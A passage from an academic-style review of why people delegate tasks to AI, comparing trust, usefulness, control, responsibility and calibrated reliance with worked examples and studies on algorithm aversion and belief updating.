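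This is nearly the reverse of the earlier models. Gefen and colleagues modeled trust as working partly through usefulness, while Samaniego Cho and colleagues model usefulness as working through trust. Venkatesh and colleagues found that attitudes no longer mattered once their model included usefulness and ease of use. AI may really be different, because its users find it harder to check than a spreadsheet. But usefulness and trust overlap so much in surveys that the same answers can often fit either order, and the researcher chooses the order before calculating the coefficients. The synthesis is good evidence that the two go together when people think about AI, but weaker evidence about which comes first.

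A recent survey looks worse for the usefulness view. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, such as booking travel and scheduling appointments. Trust in the agent and desired automation were each measured on a five-point scale. Desired automation rose by 0.47 points for each extra point of trust, but by only 0.07 for each extra point of expected financial savings, with the other factors held constant.

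But saving money is only a small part of usefulness. Wheeler and colleagues' comparison did not include a rating of how much time the agent would save or how much it would improve the result. Their question about trust, like Lubars and Tan's, may also partly measure whether people think the AI would do the task well. The survey therefore shows that trust predicts stated preferences better than expected financial savings do, but not that it predicts them better than usefulness does.

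Answers about payment followed a different pattern. People who trusted the agent more, or expected larger savings, were more likely to say they would pay something for the service. Among those willing to pay, the amount rose with expected savings but was not clearly related to trust. Some people may use trust to decide whether a service is worth considering and the expected benefit to decide how much it is worth.

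*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, examined the AI systems themselves. It found that a system's capability influences whether people accept it, as one would expect if usefulness matters. The system's role, its range of expertise and how human it seems also influence acceptance. Capability could also increase acceptance by increasing trust, so the finding about capability fits both views.

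### Delegating to save effort

Psychologists have studied saved effort separately from technology acceptance. In their 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading*, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert described how people use physical actions and external aids to reduce the mental effort a task demands. People tilt their heads to read a rotated page, write down appointments and set reminders on their phones. Whether they do so depends partly on their beliefs about their own abilities, and these beliefs can be wrong. Someone with a good memory may write everything down because they think their memory is poor.

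Offloading does not require a perfect aid. A shopping list can get lost, but people still write one because remembering twelve items is tedious and forgetting the milk does little harm. Similarly, someone may delegate to a chatbot they expect to make mistakes if the effort it saves is likely to outweigh the consequences of those mistakes.

Suppose the analyst needs 180 minutes to write her report by hand, with a 5% chance of a serious error. With the chatbot she needs 20 minutes, but thinks the chance of a serious error is 20%. She could also spend another 60 minutes checking its draft, which would bring the chance down to 5%. Her expected cost in minutes is:

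expected cost = time spent + chance of an error × time lost if there is one

If an error would take four hours to fix, writing by hand takes an expected 180 + 0.05 × 240 = 192 minutes. The table shows the expected times for the other options, and for errors that would take forty hours to fix.

| | Time spent | Chance of an error | Expected cost if an error costs 4 hours | Expected cost if an error costs 40 hours |
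|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it by hand | 180 min | 5% | 192 min | 300 min |
| Sends the chatbot's report unchecked | 20 min | 20% | 68 min | 500 min |
| Checks the chatbot's report first | 80 min | 5% | 92 min | 200 min |

When errors matter little, her best choice is to send the chatbot's report unchecked, even though she thinks the chatbot is four times as likely as she is to make a serious error. Lee and Moray's rule is that people delegate when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, so it would predict that she writes the report herself. The rule does not account for the time each option takes. When errors matter a lot, sending the report unchecked becomes the worst choice, and she should use the chatbot but check its work.

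Her beliefs about the chatbot's reliability still matter, but how much they matter depends on how much time she would lose to an error. If an error would lose her four hours, sending the report unchecked is better than writing it by hand even if she puts the chance of an error at 70%. If it would lose her forty hours, sending it unchecked is better only if she puts the chance below about 12%. A defender of the trust view could accept this, since that view also implies that trust matters more when mistakes are serious. The two views differ over minor mistakes, where the effort account predicts that people will readily delegate to systems they rate poorly.

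Trust can also save effort directly. Pavlou argued that customers who don't trust a shop have to watch every step of a purchase, which takes time. The analyst's equivalent is her 60 minutes of checking. If she trusts the chatbot enough to skip the check, her trust makes it more useful to her, although errors may get through. Trust is therefore hard to separate from saved effort, even in principle, because the effort a system saves depends on how closely its user feels the need to supervise it.

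Few people do such calculations, and the analyst's estimates could be badly wrong. She might also ignore the downsides for her manager or clients. The effort account requires only a rough version of the calculation, where people notice that a task is tedious and that a mistake would not matter much. Patton found that people used automation more when the work felt heavy, which fits this account, but we can learn little from that finding about how they weigh effort against errors.

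### What the surveys can and cannot show

Most studies of technology acceptance measure what people intend to do, but people who say they will use a system often don't. Rehman (2026), for example, set out to explain how trust turns into "reliance behavior", but surveyed 345 adults about their intention to rely on automated decision aids.

Defenders of the acceptance models can point to the study by Venkatesh and colleagues, in which employees' intention to use a system strongly predicted their actual use before the next survey, with coefficients of about 0.6. But intention and employees' sense of control over using the system together explained only 35% to 39% of the variance in use, while UTAUT explained 70% of the variance in intention. Most of the variation in use therefore had other causes, perhaps including how much suitable work employees had.

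Asking about everything in one questionnaire can also inflate the correlations between the answers. A customer who is annoyed about a late parcel may give the shop low marks for usefulness, trust and intention alike. The three answers will then correlate even if neither belief affects what the customer does. Gefen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study. A defender can reply that a general good or bad mood should affect all the ratings about equally, so it would not explain why usefulness usually predicts intention better than ease of use, or why effort expectancy loses its influence after the first weeks. That is a fair defence of the ranking of the factors, but the coefficients may still be too high. The samples are also often narrow or biased. Williams, Rana and Dwivedi (2015), in *The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT)*, reviewed studies that used the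 model and found that researchers mentioned this limitation most.

The original technology acceptance model was about voluntary use, but an employer can require people to use a system. Some of the organisations that Venkatesh and colleagues studied did so. In those organisations, the opinions of bosses and coworkers influenced employees' intention to use the system, but only in the early months. Where use was voluntary, those opinions had no significant effect. Usefulness remained the strongest predictor of intention in both settings, and intention predicted later use about equally well in each. Employees who must use a system apparently still have some choice about how much they use it, and the benefit they expect seems to influence that choice.

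Using a system is not the same as delegating to it, so even good data on use don't show that UTAUT can predict delegation. Many of the early studies concerned programs such as email, which transmit a message but leave the user to decide what to write.

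## The view that control, responsibility and enjoyment decide

Some researchers think that people decide what to delegate largely because they care who makes a decision, who takes the blame if it goes wrong, and whether they would have enjoyed the work. Someone who lets a chatbot write their emails, for example, gives up some control over the wording, although the messages still go out under their name. People may keep a task even if they believe a system is better at it, as an employee might write his own reports because he enjoys writing. They may also delegate a task to a system they don't especially trust if they would rather not answer for it.

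### Having a say in the result

The best-known experiments on control used a forecasting task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentiles that real high school students had reached on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use forecasts from a statistical model. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more money if the forecasts they used were accurate.

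The first experiment had 288 participants. Among those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered forecasts, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

To test whether people simply wanted to correct the model's mistakes, Dietvorst and colleagues reduced the size of the permitted adjustment in a second experiment, with 816 people. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5, so people who mainly wanted to correct mistakes should have found the larger allowance more attractive. Those who chose the model and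 could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles also changed them by only 5 on average.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the result but not necessarily a lot. This is a reasonable interpretation, but each participant saw only one limit on adjustments. Without other limits for comparison, they may not have realized how little an adjustment of 2 percentiles would help.

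*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) found that people gave up little to gain control. It compared control directly with other benefits in three experiments, each with about 210 people. Participants chose between algorithms and human experts that would invest their money or find them a date. Some only made a recommendation, which the participant could reject, while others acted automatically. The promised return on the investment was 3% or 21%, and the promised accuracy in finding a good match was 75% or 95%. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' preferences each factor explained.

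| | Imagined investment | Investment of a real £1 | Imagined dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better results from the algorithm | 25.5% | 24.8% | 10.1% |
| Better results from the expert | 20.1% | 21.4% | 7.5% |
| Final say over the algorithm | 1.4% | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| Final say over the expert | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 13.3% |

Control mattered slightly when people imagined investing, had no detectable effect when they invested real money, and mattered more than accuracy in dating. These results depend on the options people were offered. Few people would give up a 21% return for a 3% return just to have the final say, but control might have mattered more if the returns had been 10% and 9%.

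The difference between investing and dating may also have a practical explanation. Someone who rejects a proposed date knows whom they find attractive, which is information the algorithm may lack. Few people know how a share price will move in the next minute, which is how long the real investments lasted. A final say is therefore more useful in dating, even to someone who cares only about the result. The experiments show that people will choose an agent because it leaves them in control, but not that they value control for its own sake.

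### Answering for the outcome

Responsibility can make people keep a task or delegate it. The analyst at the insurance company may write her own report because her manager will hold her responsible for every figure. But if she also had to decide which customers' claims to reject, she might be glad to leave that to a machine.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, review earlier research on people who delegate to other people. In one study they cite, Bartling and Fischbacher showed that some people prefer to leave moral decisions to someone else, and that observers then punish them less for a selfish outcome. Steffel and colleagues found that people who choose on behalf of others delegate more often when all the options are bad. These people cared more about passing on the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise.

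Hüholt and Szech tested whether people also do this with AI by giving 800 participants, mostly students, a choice between two donations. One would pay for a mosquito net for one child, and the other for vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, in some cases to an AI and in others to another participant. They knew nothing about how the AI worked, and those who delegated would never learn which donation had been made. When participants could delegate to an AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% when they could delegate to a person. In a second study, with about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

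The second study also varied whether the donation was real. People who delegate to escape responsibility should do so more often when something is at stake. Delegation to the AI did rise, from 25.9% for imaginary donations to 29.7% for real ones, but delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify leaving a moral choice to a stranger, and may feel that "if a human decides, it should be me", whereas they can tell themselves that an AI will decide better.

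Participants' opinions of AI support this explanation to some extent. Those who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned people to these groups at random, so earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the difference. They conclude that people improve their opinion of AI to justify giving it a decision they want to avoid. If so, the wish to delegate comes before the favourable opinion in such cases, which is the reverse of the order in the trust view.

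The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The difference in ratings is less than a fifth of a point, and participants gave their ratings after choosing. Their stated reasons suggest otherwise. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, while 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. If these answers are taken at face value, many of the people who chose the AI did so because they trusted it. Hüholt and Szech treat this reason as an excuse, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether it was one. Most participants also made the decision themselves, whoever the delegate was.

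It is also uncertain whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which decision-makers were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. But they also cite Gogoll and Uhl, who found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. Someone who wants to protect their reputation could therefore reasonably choose either.

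Less responsibility might also make it easier to behave badly. Krügel and colleagues, also cited by Hüholt and Szech, found that people don't correct a machine's decision when it benefits them. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis studied selfishness more broadly, as their institute, RC Trust (2026), describes. Participants played four games in which their own interests conflicted with other people's, and either made the choices themselves or delegated them to an AI. Those who delegated still controlled how the AI behaved, for example by setting its rules or writing its prompt.

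In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split money with another, participants who delegated made more generous choices. In the other three games, which test whether players cooperate, those who delegated cooperated less. Delegating to AI therefore doesn't always make people more selfish. In all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, as the usefulness view also predicts.

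### Work people want to do themselves

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which trust predicted how much of a task people would give to an AI agent, also covered enjoyment and meaning. For each task, respondents rated how much they worried that life would be duller or less satisfying if AI took over the task completely. Those who worried more wanted less automation, but the effect was small. With other factors held constant, moving from the lowest to the highest level of worry reduced desired automation by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while moving from the lowest to the highest trust increased it by about 1.9 points.

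Fulfilment may matter more for some tasks than this average suggests, because the survey included chores such as scheduling appointments, which few people would miss. Respondents wanted the most automation in travel (an average of 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4) and the least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). Creative work was also low (1.93). But respondents also trusted AI least in mental health, so these averages don't show how much of the reluctance came from what the activities meant to them. Respondents' ratings of how much each task affected their long-term well-being or identity did not predict desired automation once the other factors were taken into account.

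Wheeler and colleagues also cite research finding that people who published text written by AI felt less ownership of it, and that some young professionals said using ChatGPT reduced their sense of accomplishment. The colleague who likes to see his name on the cover of his report may expect to feel this way. Others may discover it only after delegating, in which case it could affect whether they delegate again but not whether they start.

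Respondents also described in their own words how they would want the AI to do a task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48% asked it to carry out the task and 66% asked for help or collaboration. About a quarter asked for both. One person wanted the AI to find suitable times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference *bounded autonomy*, meaning that the AI does much of the work while the person stays involved and often makes the final decision.

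However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Other respondents may have taken this right for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task. The answers are good evidence that many people want to stay involved, but weaker evidence that they insist on making the final decision.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

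If people like to make their own decisions, some apparent dislike of machines may be attachment to their own judgement. *Algorithm aversion* means choosing a human's judgement, often one's own, over that of an algorithm that performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe how people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Other researchers then cited the paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

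Logg and colleagues doubted this. In one of their experiments, 202 participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice, "163 pounds", and then gave a final estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those who believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who believed it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The results were similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) or how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this *algorithm appreciation*. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

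Another experiment separated distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own judgement. Participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so a lower opinion of it doesn't explain the difference. Participants were somewhat more confident in themselves than in other people, which fits Lee and Moray's rule that operators compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence. Some may also have preferred their own estimate because it was theirs.

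Expertise can strengthen this attachment. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. The professionals may have been overconfident or felt that forecasting was their job, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

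Preferences also depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019, discussed in Schaap and colleagues) suggest that people are more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks, such as those involving taste or emotion, than for objective ones, such as predicting share prices. In Schaap and colleagues' own experiments, participants had no clear overall preference between the algorithm and the expert for investing but slightly preferred the expert for dating. Longoni and colleagues found that patients reject medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them.

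One explanation for these results is that people consider whether a system can do the task and whether it can take their personal circumstances into account. This may also explain why Logg and colleagues' participants accepted an algorithm's advice about attraction. They were predicting a stranger's taste, so the algorithm did not need to know anything about them. But the trust and usefulness views also include beliefs about what a system can do, so differences between tasks do not by themselves show that people value control.

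### Telling control apart from distrust

Someone who thinks that trust decides delegation can reply that wanting control is often a form of distrust, since people who doubt a system have good reason to want to overrule it. In an experiment on negotiation, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated in their place, even though delegating had economic benefits. Some said of the adviser, "I still have full control", while others who wanted to act for themselves said, "I don't trust AI bots". People may keep a decision because they want control or because they distrust the system, so their choice alone doesn't show which reason they had.

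Offering people a human delegate as well can help separate distrust of machines from a preference for deciding oneself. People who refuse to delegate because they distrust machines should be more willing to delegate to a person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested this in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

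Other experiments found similar results. Dietvorst and colleagues ran another study with 2,014 people, who could use forecasts from either an algorithm or an earlier participant. Some could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and others could not change them. The table compares the results with those of Hüholt and Szech.

| | Chose the algorithm or AI | Chose the other person |
|---|---|---|
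| Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasts fixed | 46% | 21% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasts adjustable | 69% | 41% |
| Hüholt and Szech, first study | 17% | 6.75% |
| Hüholt and Szech, second study | 27.8% | 18.3% |

In every row, people were more willing to use the machine than the other person. Letting them adjust the forecasts increased their willingness to use the algorithm by 23 percentage points and the person by 20. Distrust of machines in particular can't explain these results. However, the other people were ordinary participants, not experts, so it was reasonable to expect little of them. People who trust only their own judgement would also behave this way. Telling participants that a delegate performs better than they do, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf did, helps to rule out this explanation, but only if they believe it.

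In a stricter test, choosing brings no practical advantage, so people who still want to choose must value the choice itself. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found that a majority of people have this preference, while a substantial minority would rather not choose. This is the clearest evidence that people want control for reasons beyond distrust, although it concerns choices in general, not AI. Some people may therefore delegate because they dislike deciding, whatever they think of the system.

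Control can also increase trust, which makes the two harder to separate. In their third experiment, with 818 people, Dietvorst and colleagues made some participants accept the model's forecasts for ten students and let others adjust them. Afterwards, those who could adjust the forecasts had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. For the next ten students, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust them. Part of this difference may have arisen because participants who couldn't adjust the forecasts made none of their own, so they never found out how inaccurate theirs would have been.

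If control does increase trust, the freedom to adjust the model's forecasts increased these participants' trust in the model as well as their reliance on it. A survey of them would then show that people who trusted the model more also relied on it more, but it couldn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of control. To do that, researchers would have to measure trust before giving people any control.

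## The view that reliance should rest on evidence, not trust

Trust, usefulness and the wish for control may explain why people delegate, but not whether they should. The analyst could trust her chatbot, find it useful and keep the final say, and still send her manager a wrong total. Many researchers therefore think that neither trust in AI nor its adoption is good in itself. They argue that people should rely on a system when they have good evidence that it does the task well and that safeguards limit the harm when it fails.

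Engineers have held versions of this view since at least 1987, when Muir proposed a way to calibrate users' trust in decision aids. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped people judge how reliable the system was but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. People can therefore have fairly accurate beliefs about a system and still rely on it too much or too little. Mehrotra and colleagues also write that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and that some confuse it with appropriate reliance.

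### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), is an influential attempt to define well-founded trust in AI. They start from the idea that people trust a system to do something specific, which they call a *contract*. The analyst may trust her chatbot to add up claims correctly but not to keep her clients' data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

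Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the analyst trusts the chatbot because its interface looks professional. A company with a large budget may well build both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two often go together. But if the company swapped the model for a worse one and kept the interface, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the chatbot happens to be accurate. Distrust can also be warranted, and it can make a flawed system usable, because people who know which tasks the system does badly can avoid using it for them.

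Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. However, someone could pass this test and still trust a system too much. For example, a user might think a system is right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. When its accuracy drops to 70%, she lowers her estimate to 85%. Her estimate falls by as much as the system's accuracy, but it is 15 points too high both times. Her trust is therefore warranted by this test but not calibrated, although Jacovi and colleagues treat the two as much the same thing.

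They also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how a system reaches its answers and finding the reasoning sound, while *extrinsic* trust comes from its results in tests or in use. A patient may trust a doctor because she cites respected studies or because her past diagnoses were correct. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the tests behind it. If the insurance company tested its chatbot on tidy spreadsheets, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle the messy ones the analyst uses.

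Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, found problems with both kinds of evidence. The explanation of how a system works often comes from a second program, which may itself be wrong, and checking that program may take a third. The alternative is to judge the system without seeing inside it, by technical testing, its fit with scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts. But a medical system that does well on all of these can still miss one patient's cancer, and people rarely have all the relevant evidence. Other philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trusting AI that nobody can explain. Baron thinks it can, Fan disagrees, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron.

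A single accuracy figure can also hide which kinds of cases a system handles well. Suppose a system judges 100 insurance claims and gets 45 of 50 home claims right but only 5 of 50 car claims. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A user who knows how the errors are distributed can still follow the system on home claims and ignore it on car claims. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that trusting a model to be correct means knowing when it is likely to be right.

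### Calibrated reliance

In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments mainly from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch (2026) applied the same standard to behaviour. The review describes trust in AI as "calibrated reliance", meaning that people should rely on AI when it improves their decisions and hold back when it is unreliable, biased or not accountable enough. Because this definition concerns behaviour, it sets a standard for reliance, whatever attitude lies behind it.

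Irlenbusch warns that usage figures can't show whether people meet this standard. In one experiment in the review, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci told some applicants for technology jobs that an AI would evaluate them. This raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may have expected human recruiters to be biased, in which case they could have preferred the AI without thinking it especially fair. The number of applications alone can't show whether their choice was reasonable, but Avery and colleagues also found that AI-generated scores removed the gender gap in assessments, which suggests that it was.

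Refusing to follow AI is just as hard to interpret. When Awuah and colleagues studied the screening of teachers in Ghana, AI did better alone than when it assisted human evaluators, because the evaluators ignored its recommendations. But Wang and colleagues found that people improved loan evaluations by correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations. People may also refuse on principle. If a customer wants a person to hear her complaint because she thinks she is owed that, proof that the chatbot is accurate does not address her reason for refusing it.

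Irlenbusch defines over-reliance as relying on AI despite evidence of problems such as unreliability or bias. The usual definition is following a system when it is wrong. Suppose 99 of a system's 100 answers are right and its user can't tell which one is wrong. If she follows all 100, she over-relies once by the usual definition but never by Irlenbusch's, because the evidence favoured following every answer. Irlenbusch's definition is fairer to the user, but over-reliance is easier to measure under the usual one.

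Good performance may not be enough to justify reliance. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge who sentenced people because of the shape of their noses would violate their right to a fair trial.

### Can people trust AI at all?

Some philosophers think that it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues roughly as follows:

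1. Trusting someone involves more than predicting that they will do what one needs. One must also expect them to do it out of goodwill or because they are committed to the relationship, so that one could feel betrayed if they failed.
2. AI systems have no feelings, so they can't act out of goodwill. They also can't be morally responsible, so they can't have commitments.
3. Therefore, people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

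Ryan supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him to behave, but they don't trust him, so he could disappoint them but not betray them.

Ryan limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and accepts that people can trust the companies behind them. One practical worry is that companies that call their AI trustworthy may find it easier to blame the AI when something goes wrong. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* draws the same conclusion about medicine. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) also reaches this conclusion, but for a different reason. It argues that trust helps vulnerable people because those they trust can respond to it, which narrow AI can't do.

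Durán and Pozzi review several attempts to avoid this conclusion. Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI, which they compare to a key that makes people lock the door because they can't remove the key otherwise. But this kind of agency doesn't make a key responsible for a burglary, and it does not seem to make AI responsible either. Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a medical AI when she gives it authority over part of a decision and expects it to work as it should, and that its designers have the moral duty to ensure that it does. This leaves it unclear whether she trusts the AI or the designers. Sutrop says that trust in AI is trust in the people responsible for it, although they can't always foresee what a system that learns will do.

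Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, instead rejects the assumption that all trust is directed at someone with a will of their own:

1. People depend on more things than they can keep checking, so they have to stop questioning some of them.
2. Relying on something without questioning it is different from relying on it with doubts. Someone who crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step.
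3. People can take this unquestioning attitude towards objects, such as a climbing rope or an online calendar.
4. Therefore, people can have a form of trust in objects.

Nguyen accepts that betrayal is a sign of trust but thinks objects can betray us in a way. People feel betrayed by their own shaking hands or failing memory because they treated these as part of themselves, and they may come to treat a calendar in the same way. Ryan would call this feeling disappointment. Nguyen's argument does not refute Ryan's account of trust between people, and is not meant to, since Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others. Viehoff (2023) further objects in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that accounts like Ryan's also limit people's ability to distrust machines.

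Much of this dispute is about which attitudes count as "trust". Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation that a system will help, which Ryan would call reliance. Even if Ryan is right, the analyst still expects the system to help, and that expectation may affect what she delegates. Nguyen's account raises the more practical question of when it is reasonable to stop checking.

### When checking pays

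Suppose the analyst asks her chatbot for a figure. If it is wrong and she doesn't notice, she will lose 50 minutes putting things right. A check takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and correcting an error she has caught takes no extra time. If *p* is the chatbot's error rate, her expected cost in minutes is:

cost without checking = 50*p*

cost with checking = 5 + 0.1 × 50*p* = 5 + 5*p*

Checking is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 5 + 5*p*, so the error rate *p* must be above 5 / (0.9 × 50), or about 11%.

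| Error rate | Expected cost without checking | Expected cost with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 min | 5.1 min |
| 5% | 2.5 min | 5.25 min |
| 11% | 5.5 min | 5.55 min |
| 30% | 15.0 min | 6.5 min |

It is reasonable for her not to check the figures, even though she knows that 5% of them will be wrong. A colleague who sees her pass on a wrong figure might accuse her of over-reliance, but checking every figure would take more time than she loses to the errors. If she lost 500 minutes to each undetected error, she should check whenever the error rate was above about 1.1%.

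Her decision depends on how accurately she estimates the error rate, and it takes experiments to find out whether users know that rate. If she believes it is 5% when it is really 30%, she will skip the checks and lose an extra 8.5 minutes per figure. If she makes the opposite mistake, she will waste 2.75 minutes per figure on checking. With these numbers, trusting too much loses her about three times as much time as trusting too little.

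An average error rate can mislead her too. Suppose half her requests are for figures copied from a table, where the chatbot errs 2% of the time, and half are for calculations, where it errs 30% of the time. If she went by the 16% average, she would check everything and lose an expected 5.8 minutes per request. If she checks only the calculations, the expected loss falls to 3.75 minutes.

If she never checks, she won't learn the error rate or notice when it changes. She could check ten figures chosen at random, which would take 50 minutes. If the error rate is 30%, the chance that she finds no errors is about 4%, while at 5% it is 63%. Ten checks would probably expose a very unreliable chatbot. She couldn't determine from them whether the rate is slightly above or below 11%, since at that rate she would find no errors about 35% of the time. Occasional checks are compatible with trust in Nguyen's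 sense, which requires only a general tendency not to question.

### Decisions without a known error rate

For some decisions, nobody can say what would count as an error. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call a problem *small-world* if people can list the options and possible outcomes, and *large-world* if they can't, or if their goals are unsettled. Their argument runs:

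1. To calibrate trust in a system, people need to know which of its answers are correct, by a standard that stays the same, and their options and goals must be fixed.
2. Large-world problems don't meet these conditions. People may never find out which choice was right, and talking to an AI may change what they want.
3. Therefore, calibrated trust is the wrong standard for judging how well AI helps with large-world problems.

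Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol see delegating to AI as one strategy among many, and want AI to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals. They admit that judging decisions by how people made them is hard, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

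The example supports their conclusion less well than it seems to. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path but no reason to trust it to find the safer one, so warranted trust can describe what went wrong. Calibration also requires knowing only how often advice of that kind is right, not whether it is right in each case. A mountain rescue service could record how often people fall on each path in a storm, even though nobody knows in advance whether this hiker will. If those odds can be known, the choice between the paths is a small-world problem by Benk and Sokol's own definition.

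Benk and Sokol's argument works better for questions such as whether the insurance company should stop covering homes against floods. The directors have few similar decisions to learn from, and they may disagree about whether profit matters more than customers who can't get cover elsewhere. A chatbot that advises them has no known error rate to put into the formula for checking, although the analyst can still check the claims figures it cites. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't suit, not that trust is irrelevant. This claim is narrower than the one in their title, and they report no experiment in which trust itself led to worse decisions.

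## Do beliefs about a system follow its actual reliability?

The analyst can work out when to check her chatbot's figures only if she knows roughly how often they are wrong. Beliefs about a system also matter in the other views of delegation. Users may trust a chatbot because they overestimate it, or find it useful because they haven't noticed how long they spend correcting its work. They may also do a task themselves because they wrongly think they do it better. Researchers can test how accurate such beliefs are by fixing a system's accuracy in the laboratory and asking people how reliable they think it is.

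### How quickly people learn

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 US adults used one AI assistant for three tasks: spotting incorrect sentences, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did the tasks in a random order, with ten items in each, which gave 7,200 trials. For every item, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated how likely the AI was to get the next item right and how confident they were in themselves.

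Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these ratings with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. The calculation is simple if a *Beta distribution* describes the belief. Someone with a Beta(6, 4) belief thinks as if they had already seen ten answers, six right and four wrong. Each new right answer adds 1 to the first number, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. Suppose the analyst starts with this belief and then sees her chatbot get nine answers out of ten right:

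estimated accuracy before = 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60

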